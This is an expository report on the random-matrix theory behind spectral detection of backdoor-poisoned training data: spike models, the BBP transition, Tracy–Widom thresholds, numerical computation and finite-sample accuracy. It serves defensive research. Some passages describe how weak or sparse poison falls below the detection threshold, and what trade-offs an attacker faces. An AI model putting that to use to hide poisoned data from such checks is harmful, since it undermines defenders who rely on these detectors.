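# Tracy–Widom fluctuations and false-alarm thresholds for spectral detection of poisoned data

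## The decision behind a spectral alarm

Spectral detection of poisoned data searches a machine-learning training set for tampered examples by examining the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. The usual sign of tampering is a largest eigenvalue well above the rest. But noise alone makes the largest eigenvalue vary from one data set to the next, so a detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The Tracy–Widom law is a probability distribution that describes this variation when the data contain only noise. A user who will accept, say, one false alarm in a hundred clean data sets can use it to compute the threshold.

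### Poisoning as extra variance

Data poisoning is an attack on a model through its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts these attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen ones. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger pattern. In BadNets, the first backdoor attack (2017), the attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Such an attack hardly changes accuracy on ordinary images, so the usual accuracy tests do not reveal it. Defenders therefore have a reason to inspect the training data.

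A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to make a network misclassify images that carry a trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in one class, the networks misclassified close to 90% of the test images carrying the trigger, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%. In some runs the trigger was one altered pixel. The poisoned images stood out in the learned representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each image, but not in the raw pixel values. Tran, Li and Mądry suggest that training leads the network to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone predicts the label. The target class then consists of a large clean group and a small poisoned one, with different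 average representations.

A difference in averages turns into variance in the following way. Suppose that a fraction ε of the examples in a class carries poison, and that their mean differs from the clean mean by a vector δ. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between the two group means, at distance ε|δ| from the clean one and (1 − ε)|δ| from the poisoned one. Averaging the squared distances, each weighted by the size of its group, gives

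(1 − ε) · ε²|δ|² + ε · (1 − ε)²|δ|² = ε(1 − ε)|δ|².

The split adds this variance to the variance within the groups, all of it along δ. Tran and colleagues derive the same term in matrix form, showing that the mixture's covariance is the weighted average of the two groups' covariances plus ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

Suppose the features within each group are white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The class as a whole then has variance 1 + h along δ, where h = ε(1 − ε)|δ|², and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to δ. Statisticians call the direction of δ a spike and h its strength. If the noise has variance σ² instead, the strength is h/σ². If the poisoned group has a different covariance from the clean group, the average within-group covariance shifts by ε times the difference, which is usually a small correction when ε is small.

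Measurements on real networks show the same concentration in one direction. When Tran and his co-authors added mislabelled planes to the class of birds, the largest singular value of the representations, a measure of spread along the leading direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also model backdoored data as two Gaussian groups with a shared covariance. Their predictions closely matched the behaviour of logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes, which supports the mixture as a model of how poison affects a classifier, though they did not test the mixture's eigenvalues. They also found that the attack's success peaks at a finite training-trigger strength and then declines, so an attacker has no reason to make the trigger as strong as possible.

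The formula for h is nearly linear in the poisoned fraction and quadratic in the shift. An attacker who halves the number of poisoned examples therefore roughly halves the spike, unless the remaining ones are moved to about 1.4 times their original distance from the clean mean. This probably helps explain the observation by Vassilev and colleagues that filtering the training data works better against attackers who control a relatively large share of it than against stealthy ones.

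As a running example, suppose one class has n = 5,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, each described by p = 500 features with white Gaussian noise of variance 1. The ratio c = p/n is 0.1. Suppose also that 5% of the examples, or 250, are poisoned with a shift of length 3. The spike strength is then 0.0475 × 9, or about 0.43. This shift is not visible in the lengths of individual vectors, because the squared length of a clean example averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32, and the poison adds only about 8. Tran and his co-authors saw something similar in their networks. The lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped heavily, but their projections onto the leading direction separated.

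### What pure noise looks like

The sample covariance matrix is the p × p table of variances and covariances computed from the data after subtracting each feature's mean. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest sample variance along any direction. The second eigenvalue is the greatest sample variance along any direction perpendicular to the first direction, and so on down to the p-th.

White noise has a true variance of 1 in every direction, so all the population eigenvalues equal 1, but the sample eigenvalues vary. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical sample of ten observations on ten independent variables, where they range from 0.003 to 3.07. Someone who did not know the data were noise might well conclude that a few directions matter a great deal and others hardly at all.

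The spread comes from selecting directions after seeing the data. In the running example, the sample variance along a direction fixed in advance is 1, with a standard error of √(2/n), or about 0.02. The largest eigenvalue is the sample variance along the direction in 500 dimensions where the noise varies most, and it is about 1.73.

The Marchenko–Pastur law makes this precise. Let n and p grow together with their ratio held at c, where c is at most 1. The histogram of the sample eigenvalues then settles down to the density

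f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx), for x between a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)².

The interval from a to b is the bulk, and b is the bulk edge. The bulk runs from 0.468 to 1.732 with ten examples per feature (c = 0.1), from 0.25 to 2.25 with four, and from 0 to 4 with one. More data narrows the bulk, but slowly. With 500 features, lowering the edge to 1.1 would take about 210,000 examples.

The law concerns proportions, so alone it would allow a few noise eigenvalues to lie well above b. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) states a companion result that rules this out in the limit, because the largest noise eigenvalue converges to the edge. An eigenvalue that stays clear of the edge as the data grow is therefore evidence that the data are not white noise.

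### When a spike leaves the bulk

One might expect any extra variance to show up in the largest eigenvalue, if only slightly. In the limit it does not. Baik and Silverstein studied the spiked model, in which the population variance is 1 in all but a fixed number of directions. With a single spike of strength h ≤ √c, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to (1 + √c)², exactly as for pure noise. With h > √c it converges to

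(1 + h)(1 + c/h),

which lies above the edge. One spike pushes out at most one eigenvalue.

The value √c is the critical strength, and the change there is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), they worked out how the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on either side of the critical strength for complex-valued Gaussian data. In the running example the critical strength is 0.316. A direction with that strength has a true variance of 1.316, well below the bulk's upper edge of 1.732. It stays hidden because directions with a true variance of only 1 reach sample variances above 1.316 by chance.

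A poisoned class does not quite satisfy the conditions of Baik and Silverstein's theorem, which requires each example to be built from independent, identically distributed variables. Membership of the poisoned group takes only two values, so its distribution is very different from that of the noise in the other directions. The factor model in *How Weak Are Weak Factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) covers this case. It treats the data as Gaussian noise plus a fixed signal, in which each example has a score along one direction, and it assumes no distribution for the scores. If the score is the centred yes-or-no label for poison, the signal strength is ε(1 − ε)|δ|², where ε is the actual poisoned fraction of the sample. The critical value is again √c, and the outlier appears at the same location.

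The direction matters as well as the eigenvalue, because a defender who wants to find the poisoned examples will look along the leading eigenvector. The survey *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limit of the squared overlap between that eigenvector and the true direction (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none). It is (1 − c/h²)/(1 + c/h) above the critical strength and zero at or below it. For the running example the formulas give these values:

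| Spike strength h | Length of δ at 5% poison | Length of δ at 1% poison | Limit of the largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.732 | 0 |
| 0.316 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 1.732 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 1.800 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 2.200 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 3.150 | 0.93 |

These results describe infinitely large data sets. Baik and Silverstein compared their predictions with simulated samples at c = 0.5, for spikes that should produce eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. One Gaussian sample with 1,000 features gave 3.78 and 4.59, and one with 100 features gave 3.55 and 4.66. Samples of ±1 variables were about as close. The agreement is good, but both spikes were far above the critical strength, which is 0.71 at that ratio. Near the critical strength, real data sets show a gradual change instead of the sharp one predicted in the limit.

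### An outlier is not yet poison

A defender who sees a high eigenvalue has three questions to answer, each requiring different evidence: whether it is an outlier, meaning that it lies further above the bulk edge than chance explains; whether poison caused it; and which examples to remove.

The eigenvalues alone cannot show whether poison caused a spike, because any subgroup with a mean of its own produces one, and a natural subgroup is often larger than a poisoned one. For a class that consists of two equal halves, the factor ε(1 − ε) in h is 0.25, about five times its value at 5% poison. In the running example, the two halves would need to differ by only 1.1 to reach the critical strength, compared with 2.6 for 5% poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to test their method on mixed classes, and it still worked. Vassilev and colleagues report a more general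 result, that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack.

Removing poison requires a much stronger signal than detecting it. Tran and colleagues prove that removing the most extreme examples along the leading direction eliminates essentially all the poison if |δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group. At 5% poison and σ² = 1, this means a shift of about 11 and a spike strength of 5.7, eighteen times the critical strength. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to optimise the constant. Still, the gap is wide enough that a defender may have good grounds for an alarm but no reliable way to identify the poisoned examples. Their algorithm discards the highest-scoring examples in every class without first testing whether the class contains poison. The rest of this report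 focuses on the two decisions that come before removal, whether there is an outlier and whether poison explains it.

### False alarms, misses and the bare edge

The detector raises an alarm when the largest eigenvalue exceeds a threshold t. The simplest null hypothesis here is that the class is white noise of variance 1. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. A miss is the absence of an alarm when a spike is present, and the power is the probability of an alarm for a given spike. Raising t reduces both the false-alarm rate and the power. Analysts usually fix a tolerable α, find the t that yields it, and then work out how strong a spike has to be before the test will probably catch it.

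The meaning of an alarm depends on the null hypothesis. A calibrated α is the false-alarm rate only under the null used to calculate it, and "white noise" and "not poisoned" are different nulls. If the merged class of cats and dogs sets off the alarm, a test for white noise has worked correctly, because the class is not white noise. A security team looking for poisoning would count the same alarm as false.

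A spectral alarm can miss structure that is certainly present. Johnstone retells a case from finance in which Stephen Brown simulated stock returns driven by four common factors, with parameters fitted to the New York Stock Exchange. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 securities, only the dominant market factor was visible among the eigenvalues. Matthew Harding later explained that the other three factors lay below the critical strength. The alarm would miss poison with a small enough h in the same way.

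The largest noise eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge, and spikes above the critical strength land beyond it, but the edge is a poor alarm threshold because pure noise can exceed it in a finite sample. Johnstone gives an example with ten observations on ten variables, where the edge is 4 and the largest observed eigenvalue is 4.25. The Tracy–Widom approximation puts the chance of exceeding 4.25 under pure noise at 6%, so the value is not significant at the customary 5% level, even though the largest eigenvalues in three simulated noise samples were only 2.91, 3.40 and 3.50.

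The problem does not go away in large data sets. Chiani (2015), in *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart*, proved that for real-valued white noise the probability that every eigenvalue lies within the limiting bulk tends to 0.6921. When p is smaller than n, the largest and smallest eigenvalues become independent in the limit and behave alike at their respective edges, so the probability of staying below the upper edge is the square root of that figure, about 0.83. Roughly 17% of clean samples, one in six, have an eigenvalue above the bare edge. (For complex-valued data, common in radio engineering, the corresponding share is about 3%, so rules of thumb from that field do not carry over.)

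This is compatible with convergence to the edge. As n grows, the distance between the largest noise eigenvalue and the edge shrinks, with order n to the power −2/3 (about 0.007 in the running example), but the share of samples in which the eigenvalue lies above the edge stays the same. A detector with its threshold at the edge, 1.732, would raise a false alarm on about one clean class in six, even with ten times as many examples and features. The threshold has to lie above the edge by some multiple of that distance, and the multiple depends on α through the distribution of the largest noise eigenvalue.

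## The Tracy–Widom law and the threshold it gives

The shape of the Marchenko–Pastur density near the bulk edge determines the typical distance between the largest noise eigenvalue and the edge. The Tracy–Widom law gives the distribution of the eigenvalue's deviation from the edge, measured in units of that distance.

### The scale of the fluctuations

The density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the bulk edge like a square root. Let t be the distance below the edge b, so that x = b − t. The factor √(b − x) in the Marchenko–Pastur density is then √t, and for small t the other factors stay close to their values at b. Near the edge the density is therefore approximately

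K√t, where K = 1 / (π c^(3/4) (1 + √c)²).

Multiplying by the number of eigenvalues, p, and integrating from 0 to t gives the expected number of eigenvalues within distance t of the edge:

(2/3) p K t^(3/2).

The largest eigenvalue should lie roughly where this count reaches 1, at a distance t = (3/(2pK))^(2/3). Since p = cn, this distance is proportional to n^(−2/3) when c is fixed. In the running example, K is about 1.03 and the distance is about 0.020. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, explains the exponent the same way.

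The exponent depends on the density falling to zero as a square root at the edge. If the density stopped abruptly at some positive height, the count would be proportional to t, and the last eigenvalue would lie within a distance of order 1/n of the edge. The square root leaves few eigenvalues near the edge, so the last ones are far apart. The 500 eigenvalues of the running example fill an interval of length 1.265, so their average spacing is 0.0025, about an eighth of the width of the edge region that contains the last one.

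The same count suggests a unit of measurement. If a length σ satisfies pKσ^(3/2) = 1/π, then the expected number of eigenvalues within s units of the edge is (2/(3π)) s^(3/2), whatever the values of n, p and c. Solving for σ gives

σ = n^(−2/3) c^(−1/6) (1 + √c)^(4/3).

This is the Tracy–Widom scale, about 0.0072 in the running example. Because n, p and c drop out of the count, it is at least plausible that a single table of probabilities could serve data sets of every size. (The factor 1/π is a convention that makes the unit fit the formulas below.)

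The sample variance along a fixed direction is an ordinary average, and its standard error shrinks only like n to the power −1/2. If n and p both grow eightfold, it falls by a factor of 2.8, while the Tracy–Widom scale falls by a factor of 4. At the size of the running example, the largest eigenvalue also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.009 against 0.02. This is because it is a maximum over a great many directions, so if the noise happens to be weak along a direction that might have given the maximum, another direction can give it instead.

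### The definition of the law

Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Subtracting a centre μ, which lies very near the bulk edge, and dividing by the scale σ turns it into a score, s = (λ₁ − μ)/σ. The Tracy–Widom law for real-valued data, TW1, is the distribution that this score approaches for white Gaussian noise as n and p grow. Its distribution function F₁(s), the probability of a score no greater than s, is

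F₁(s) = exp( −½ ∫ [ q(x) + (x − s) q(x)² ] dx ), with the integral running from s to ∞.

The function q solves a differential equation called Painlevé II,

q″(x) = x q(x) + 2 q(x)³,

where q″ is the second derivative. It also has to approach the Airy function Ai(x) as x becomes large. The Airy function is the solution of the simpler equation Ai″(x) = x Ai(x) that dies away for large positive x, and it oscillates for negative x. Where q is small, the cubic term hardly matters and the two equations nearly coincide, which is why q can start out as an Airy function on the right. Stuart Hastings and Bryce McLeod proved in 1980 that exactly one function meets both conditions. Painlevé II is one of six exceptional equations that the French mathematician Paul Painlevé identified around the end of the nineteenth century, and its solutions are in general new functions, with no expression in terms of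 familiar ones.

The formula makes F₁ rise from 0 to 1, as a distribution function should. When s is large and positive, the integral covers only the region where q is tiny, so the exponent is close to 0 and F₁ is close to 1. As s decreases, the integral covers more of q, which grows like √(−x/2) as x → −∞, so the integral becomes large and F₁ falls to 0.

Complex-valued data have a law of their own, F₂, which leaves out the first term in the bracket and the factor ½:

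F₂(s) = exp( −∫ (x − s) q(x)² dx ), again from s to ∞.

The two laws are linked by F₁(s)² = F₂(s) · exp(−∫ q(x) dx). There is a second formula for F₂ that makes its meaning easier to see. Bornemann (2009), in *On the Numerical Evaluation of Distributions in Random Matrix Theory*, writes it as F₂(s) = det(I − K), where K is now the Airy kernel,

K(x, y) = [Ai(x) Ai′(y) − Ai′(x) Ai(y)] / (x − y),

for x and y above s. This is a Fredholm determinant, which extends the determinant of a matrix to a function of two continuous variables. Its expansion is a calculation by inclusion and exclusion. It starts from 1, subtracts the expected number of eigenvalues above s, adds the expected number of pairs above s, subtracts the triples, and so on. The total is the probability that no eigenvalue lies above s.

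### The shape of the law

TW1 has mean −1.2065 and variance 1.6078 (Tracy and Widom, 2008, *The Distributions of Random Matrix Theory and their Applications*), so its standard deviation is 1.27. In the running example, the largest noise eigenvalue therefore averages about 1.723, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The mean lies below the edge because the eigenvalue density thins out near the edge. The skewness is 0.29, so the right tail is somewhat longer than the left.

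False alarms come from the right tail. For large s the integral in F₁ is small and q is nearly the Airy function, so 1 − F₁(s) is close to half the area under the Airy function to the right of s. This gives

1 − F₁(s) ≈ exp(−(2/3) s^(3/2)) / (4√π s^(3/4)).

Because its exponent is proportional to s^(3/2), the right tail falls faster than that of an exponential distribution, where the exponent is proportional to s, but more slowly than that of a normal distribution, where it is proportional to s². The left tail falls much faster than the right, like exp(−|s|³/24).

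The tails differ because eigenvalues repel each other. The joint density of the noise eigenvalues contains a factor |xᵢ − xⱼ| for every pair, so it is zero when two eigenvalues coincide. A single eigenvalue can move up into the empty space beyond the edge without disturbing the others. For the largest eigenvalue to be unusually low, all those just below it must also crowd downwards, which is far less probable. This repulsion also makes neighbouring eigenvalues dependent, and Bornemann computed a correlation of 0.51 between the largest two in the limit for complex matrices.

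Replacing TW1 with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance would do little harm at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the normal quantile is 0.88 and the true one is 0.98. The error grows at lower false-alarm rates. For a rate of one in a million, the normal distribution gives a threshold of s = 4.8, but under TW1 the chance of exceeding 4.8 is about 35 in a million.

### From Gaussian matrices to covariance matrices

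Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found these laws by studying square matrices of Gaussian noise, symmetric about the diagonal, rather than covariance matrices. Physicists use such noise matrices to model complicated quantum systems. In 1994 Tracy and Widom identified F₂ as the limiting law of the largest eigenvalue when the entries are complex, and in 1996 they derived F₁ for real entries.

Statisticians at that time had no usable formula for the distribution of the largest noise eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. They had known the joint density of all the noise eigenvalues since 1939, when five authors published it independently, but it is hard to derive the distribution of the largest one from it. Constantine (1963) gave an exact formula, but it involves an alternating series that, as Johnstone notes, converges very slowly even for small n and p.

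Kurt Johansson supplied the complex case in 2000. He was studying a model of random growth, and one of his limit theorems turned out to describe the largest eigenvalue of a complex covariance matrix, with F₂ as the limit. Johnstone then proved the real case, which is the one that most statistical work needs. His theorem concerns an n × p table X of independent standard normal numbers and the largest eigenvalue l₁ of XᵀX, which is n times the covariance matrix when the mean is known to be zero. It uses the constants

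μ = (√(n−1) + √p)² and σ = (√(n−1) + √p) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√p)^(1/3).

If n and p grow with n/p approaching a fixed number of at least 1, the distribution of (l₁ − μ)/σ converges to TW1. When there are more features than examples, the same result holds with n and p exchanged.

The proof begins with complex data, where the algebra is easier. For every finite n and p, the probability that all the eigenvalues lie below t is exactly a Fredholm determinant. Its kernel is built from Laguerre polynomials, a classical family suited to the density of covariance eigenvalues. With a suitable damping factor, a Laguerre polynomial oscillates up to its largest zero and then decays, much as the Airy function does near x = 0. Johnstone obtains the centre and the scale by lining up the two curves. In his plot for n = p = 10, they look very similar near the largest zero, which helps explain why the law is useful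 even for modest n and p. As n and p grow, the Laguerre kernel converges to the Airy kernel and the determinant converges to F₂.

For real data, the square of the probability equals the complex-data probability multiplied by a correction factor. Tracy and Widom had already found the limit of the corresponding factor for symmetric matrices, exp(−∫ q(x) dx), and Johnstone shows that the factor for covariance matrices has the same limit. F₁ is the square root of the product of this limit and the limit of the complex-data probability.

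A defender can't tell from one data set whether n/p approaches a fixed number, because the same n and p could belong to a sequence in which the ratio converges or to one in which it does not. El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, removed this difficulty by proving that the same limit holds, with the same centre and scale, when n/p tends to infinity or to zero, as long as both n and p grow.

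### The test as a recipe

The theorem turns a tolerated false-alarm rate into a threshold in four steps.

1. Subtract each feature's mean, form the sample covariance matrix, and find its largest eigenvalue λ₁. If the noise variance is known but is not 1, divide λ₁ by it.

2. Compute the centre and the scale from the size of the data:

   μ = (√(n − ½) + √(p − ½))² / n

   σ = (√(n − ½) + √(p − ½)) · (1/√(n − ½) + 1/√(p − ½))^(1/3) / n

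3. Choose the false-alarm rate α and look up the score s that TW1 exceeds with probability α.

4. Raise an alarm if λ₁ is greater than μ + sσ.

The constants in step 2 come from Ma (2012), *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, which replaces Johnstone's n − 1 and p with n − 1/2 and p − 1/2 to improve the approximation at finite sizes. Dividing by n converts the constants to the scale of the covariance matrix. Here σ is the Tracy–Widom scale, not the standard deviation of the noise. Strictly, estimating the means uses up one example, so Ma replaces n with n − 1 throughout, including in the divisor of the covariance matrix. In the running example, this moves the centre by less than 0.0001.

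For n = 5,000 and p = 500, the two square roots are 70.707 and 22.349. Their sum is 93.057, and squaring it and dividing by 5,000 gives the centre, μ = 1.7319. The scale is 93.057 × 0.38905 / 5,000 = 0.00724. Tracy and Widom tabulate the scores for rates from 1% to 10%, and the tail formula with its next correction terms gives the score for a rate of one in a million. The resulting thresholds are as follows.

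| False-alarm rate α | Score s | Threshold for λ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.450 | 1.735 |
| 5% | 0.979 | 1.739 |
| 2% | 1.598 | 1.743 |
| 1% | 2.023 | 1.747 |
| One in a million | 6.26 | 1.777 |

The calculation also works in reverse, from an observed eigenvalue to a false-alarm probability. An eigenvalue of 1.750 has a score of (1.750 − 1.7319)/0.00724 = 2.5, which pure noise exceeds in about 0.4% of samples. Johnstone also gives a rule of thumb that needs no table, which is that about 95% of noise samples fall below μ + σ and 99% below μ + 2σ.

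The thresholds are close together because the scale of the fluctuations is small and the tail of the distribution falls quickly. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by less than 0.008. Lowering it by a further factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, raises the threshold by only another 0.03, or just under 2%. With ten times as many examples and features, the 1% and one-in-a-million thresholds would be closer still, at about 1.736 and 1.742.

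A very strict false-alarm rate therefore does little to hinder detection when the spike is well above the critical strength. With a spike of strength 0.5, the largest eigenvalue converges to 1.800, which is above every threshold in the table. The poison in the running example has a strength of about 0.43 and a limiting eigenvalue of 1.761. This is above the 1% threshold but below the one-in-a-million threshold, so the choice of α can determine whether the test detects a spike this weak.

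The closeness also leaves little room for error in the noise variance. If the true variance is 1.01 and the defender assumes 1, the noise eigenvalues are all 1% larger than expected. The largest is then about 0.017 above its expected value, more than twice the distance between the 5% and 1% thresholds.

### Testing the next eigenvalue

Sometimes the largest eigenvalue already has an innocent explanation, such as a known subgroup within the class, and the defender wants to know whether the second is also too large to be noise. Johnstone proves that if r directions have extra variance and all the others are white noise, the sample eigenvalue in position r + 1 is less likely to exceed any given level than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise with p − r features. A threshold computed for p − r features therefore has a false-alarm rate no higher than it would have on pure noise of that size.

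The proof uses an interlacing property of symmetric matrices. Deleting r rows and the matching columns leaves a smaller matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the original's (r + 1)th largest eigenvalue. Deleting the rows and columns of the directions with extra variance leaves the covariance matrix of pure noise. In the running example, allowing for one known direction replaces 500 with 499 in the recipe and lowers the thresholds by less than 0.001.

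Johnstone tried the method on 162 recordings of a speech sound, each described by its strength at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were far larger than the rest, and several more looked slightly too large in a plot. He estimated the noise variance from the remaining eigenvalues and found a 1% threshold of 1,768 for the fourth, whose actual value was 3,447. By the same argument, the fifth through twelfth were also too large. He concluded that the small rise in the plot was a real departure from equal variances.

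### How software computes the quantiles

The score for a given α must be computed numerically, because F₁ has no expression in elementary functions. The most obvious method works directly from the definition. It starts at a large x, where q equals the Airy function to machine precision, then solves the Painlevé equation leftwards in small steps and adds up the integrals. Bornemann tested this on F₂, which uses the same q, with a standard solver starting from x = 12. The error in q grew exponentially, and the solution broke down at about x = −5.57. Before that point, the error in F₂ had reached 0.00009.

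The equation itself magnifies small errors, so a better solver would not fix the problem. Suppose that q starts out as θ·Ai(x) for some number θ near 1. If θ is slightly less than 1, the solution ends up oscillating around zero as x moves left. If θ is slightly more than 1, the solution goes to infinity at a finite x. Only θ = 1 gives the steady growth like √(−x/2) that the law requires. In Bornemann's calculations, the solution blows up at x = −8.0 when θ exceeds 1 by 10⁻⁸, and at x = −12.2 when the excess is 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to register in ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

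Gu (2025) encountered the same problem in *The Instability of Painlevé Equations in Recovering Largest Eigenvalue Distributions*. Gu integrated the equation with a higher-order solver and estimated that rounding errors at the starting point grow to roughly 10⁻⁴ near x = 0. The resulting values of F₂ stayed within 0.0003 of those from the determinant formula. That is accurate enough to draw the curve, but Gu considers the determinant formula more stable and accurate.

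Michael Prähofer and Herbert Spohn solved the differential equation accurately by carrying up to 1,500 significant digits, so the errors could grow without reaching the digits that matter. Others fix the known behaviour of q at both ends of an interval and solve for the values in between, which prevents an error at one end from growing uncontrollably. With this approach, the best solver in Bornemann's comparison computed F₂ with an error below 10⁻¹³.

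The determinant formula avoids the differential equation. Bornemann's method picks m points x₁, …, xₘ above s, with weights w₁, …, wₘ that approximate an integral by a weighted sum. It then builds the m × m matrix with entries √wᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) √wⱼ, subtracts it from the identity matrix, and takes the determinant of the result. The number of correct digits roughly doubles when m doubles. For F₂(−2), the error was 0.03 with 8 points, 5 × 10⁻⁶ with 16 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with 32, and it reached the limit of double precision with 64. Computing 401 values took 0.69 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the 282 values that direct integration could reach.

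For real-valued data the same program works with a simpler kernel, ½ Ai((x + y)/2), because Patrik Ferrari and Herbert Spohn proved in 2005 that its determinant is F₁. Inverse interpolation in a table of F₁ then gives the quantiles. Ma obtained percentiles by the same kind of interpolation.

These differences in accuracy hardly matter at ordinary thresholds. An error of 0.0001 in F₁ changes a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% to at most 1.01%. But the same error is a hundred times a rate of one in a million, so a defender who wants a threshold that strict should use the determinant or the tail formula. At that threshold, the leading term of the tail formula is within about 5% of the true TW1 tail probability.

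## How accurate the threshold is at finite sample sizes

The Tracy–Widom law is a limit, and the limit theorem alone does not bound the error for a data set with 5,000 examples and 500 features. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate might produce 4% or 7%. For white Gaussian data, the error depends on how strict the threshold is. The approximation is excellent at false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, even for very small data sets. At a rate of one in a million, the best general theorem gives no useful guarantee, so a defender needs other evidence that the threshold is accurate.

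### Why the recipe subtracts one half

Johnstone's original constants use n − 1 and p, while the recipe above uses n − ½ and p − ½. The limit theorem does not favour either choice. El Karoui points out that adding any fixed numbers to n and p leaves the limit unchanged. At finite sizes the choice does matter. Adding a to p in the formula for the centre moves the centre by about

a · (1/√p) / (1/√n + 1/√p)^(1/3)

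In Tracy–Widom units, this is close to a · p^(−1/3) when n is much larger than p, and it shrinks slowly as p grows. In the running example it is still 0.115a.

A badly chosen shift therefore leaves an error of order min(n, p)^(−1/3) in the probabilities. Ma proved that subtracting ½ from both n and p reduces the error to order min(n, p)^(−2/3), and notes that El Karoui had obtained a parallel result for complex data. When the smaller dimension is 500, these powers are 0.126 and 0.016. (Both results are for pure Gaussian noise. The proven rates for other distributions are slower, and a spike near the critical strength also slows convergence.)

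The half comes from an exact relation between real and complex noise that Peter Forrester and Eric Rains found. If you pool the eigenvalues of a real n × p noise table and an independent real one with an extra row and column, then keep every second eigenvalue, starting with the second largest, those you keep have exactly the same distribution as the eigenvalues of a complex n × p table. Bornemann (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansions of Gaussian and Laguerre Ensembles at the Soft Edge III*, uses this relation to explain the shift. For complex data, plain n and p give an error of order −2/3. The two real tables have n and n + 1 rows, so using n − ½ and n + ½ instead places them symmetrically around the complex table, and their larger errors cancel.

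The same shift speeds up convergence for symmetric matrices of real Gaussian noise. *A Note on Optimal Soft Edge Expansions for the Gaussian β Ensembles* (Forrester, Rahman and Shen, 2025) reports that the eigenvalue density near the edge of an N × N matrix approaches its limit at the rate N^(−2/3) when the centring and scaling constants use N − ½, but only at N^(−1/3) when they use N. No other choice of centre and scale gives a faster rate than N^(−2/3).

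### Simulations at ordinary false-alarm rates

Ma tested both sets of constants by drawing 40,000 noise tables of each size and counting how often the largest eigenvalue exceeded the Tracy–Widom threshold. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate with the old constants, then the rate with the new ones.

| Examples × features | Nominal 10% | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 9.8%, 9.2% | 5.0%, 4.7% | 1.3%, 1.2% |
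| 100 × 100 | 9.8%, 9.8% | 4.9%, 4.9% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
| 400 × 100 | 9.2%, 9.8% | 4.6%, 4.9% | 0.9%, 1.0% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 7.7%, 9.8% | 3.7%, 4.8% | 0.6%, 0.9% |
| 5,000 × 5 | 6.7%, 9.5% | 3.1%, 4.7% | 0.6%, 0.8% |

The sampling error is about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points in the three columns, so the new constants are indistinguishable from exact at 100 × 100 and 400 × 100. With the old constants, the error grows as the data table becomes longer and thinner. This follows from the formula for the centre, where the new constants add ½ to the first number and subtract ½ from the second. The two changes cancel for a square table, but at 5,000 × 5 they lower the centre by 0.28 Tracy–Widom units. The old threshold is too high by about that amount, so it raises too few alarms and misses some weak spikes.

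In the running example, the two centres differ by only 0.04 units. A defender who used the old constants for a 5% test would get an actual false-alarm rate of about 4.7%.

The 2 × 2 result is surprising for a theorem about infinitely large tables, but the agreement holds only in the upper tail. The law puts 10% of its probability below a score of −2.78, and none of Ma's 2 × 2 samples could fall there, because the eigenvalue cannot be negative and zero corresponds to a score of −2.08. This mismatch does not affect a detector that flags only large eigenvalues.

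The Tracy–Widom approximation is less accurate for very elongated tables. El Karoui drew 10,000 samples for each of several such shapes and found that the more elongated the table, the larger its shorter side must be for a good fit. At 50 × 50,000, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 4.3%. The fit was worse in the lower tail, where 2.1% of the samples fell below the nominal 1% point. Still, at the thresholds a detector would use, the false-alarm rates were close to nominal for every shape.

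### What the theorem guarantees in the far tail

A defender who scans many classes or many data sets needs a much lower false-alarm rate for each test. No simulation of 40,000 samples can check a rate of one in a million, because it would on average contain 0.04 false alarms. Ma's theorem is the natural substitute. It bounds the difference between the true and nominal false-alarm rates at score s by

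C · min(n, p)^(−2/3) · exp(−s/2).

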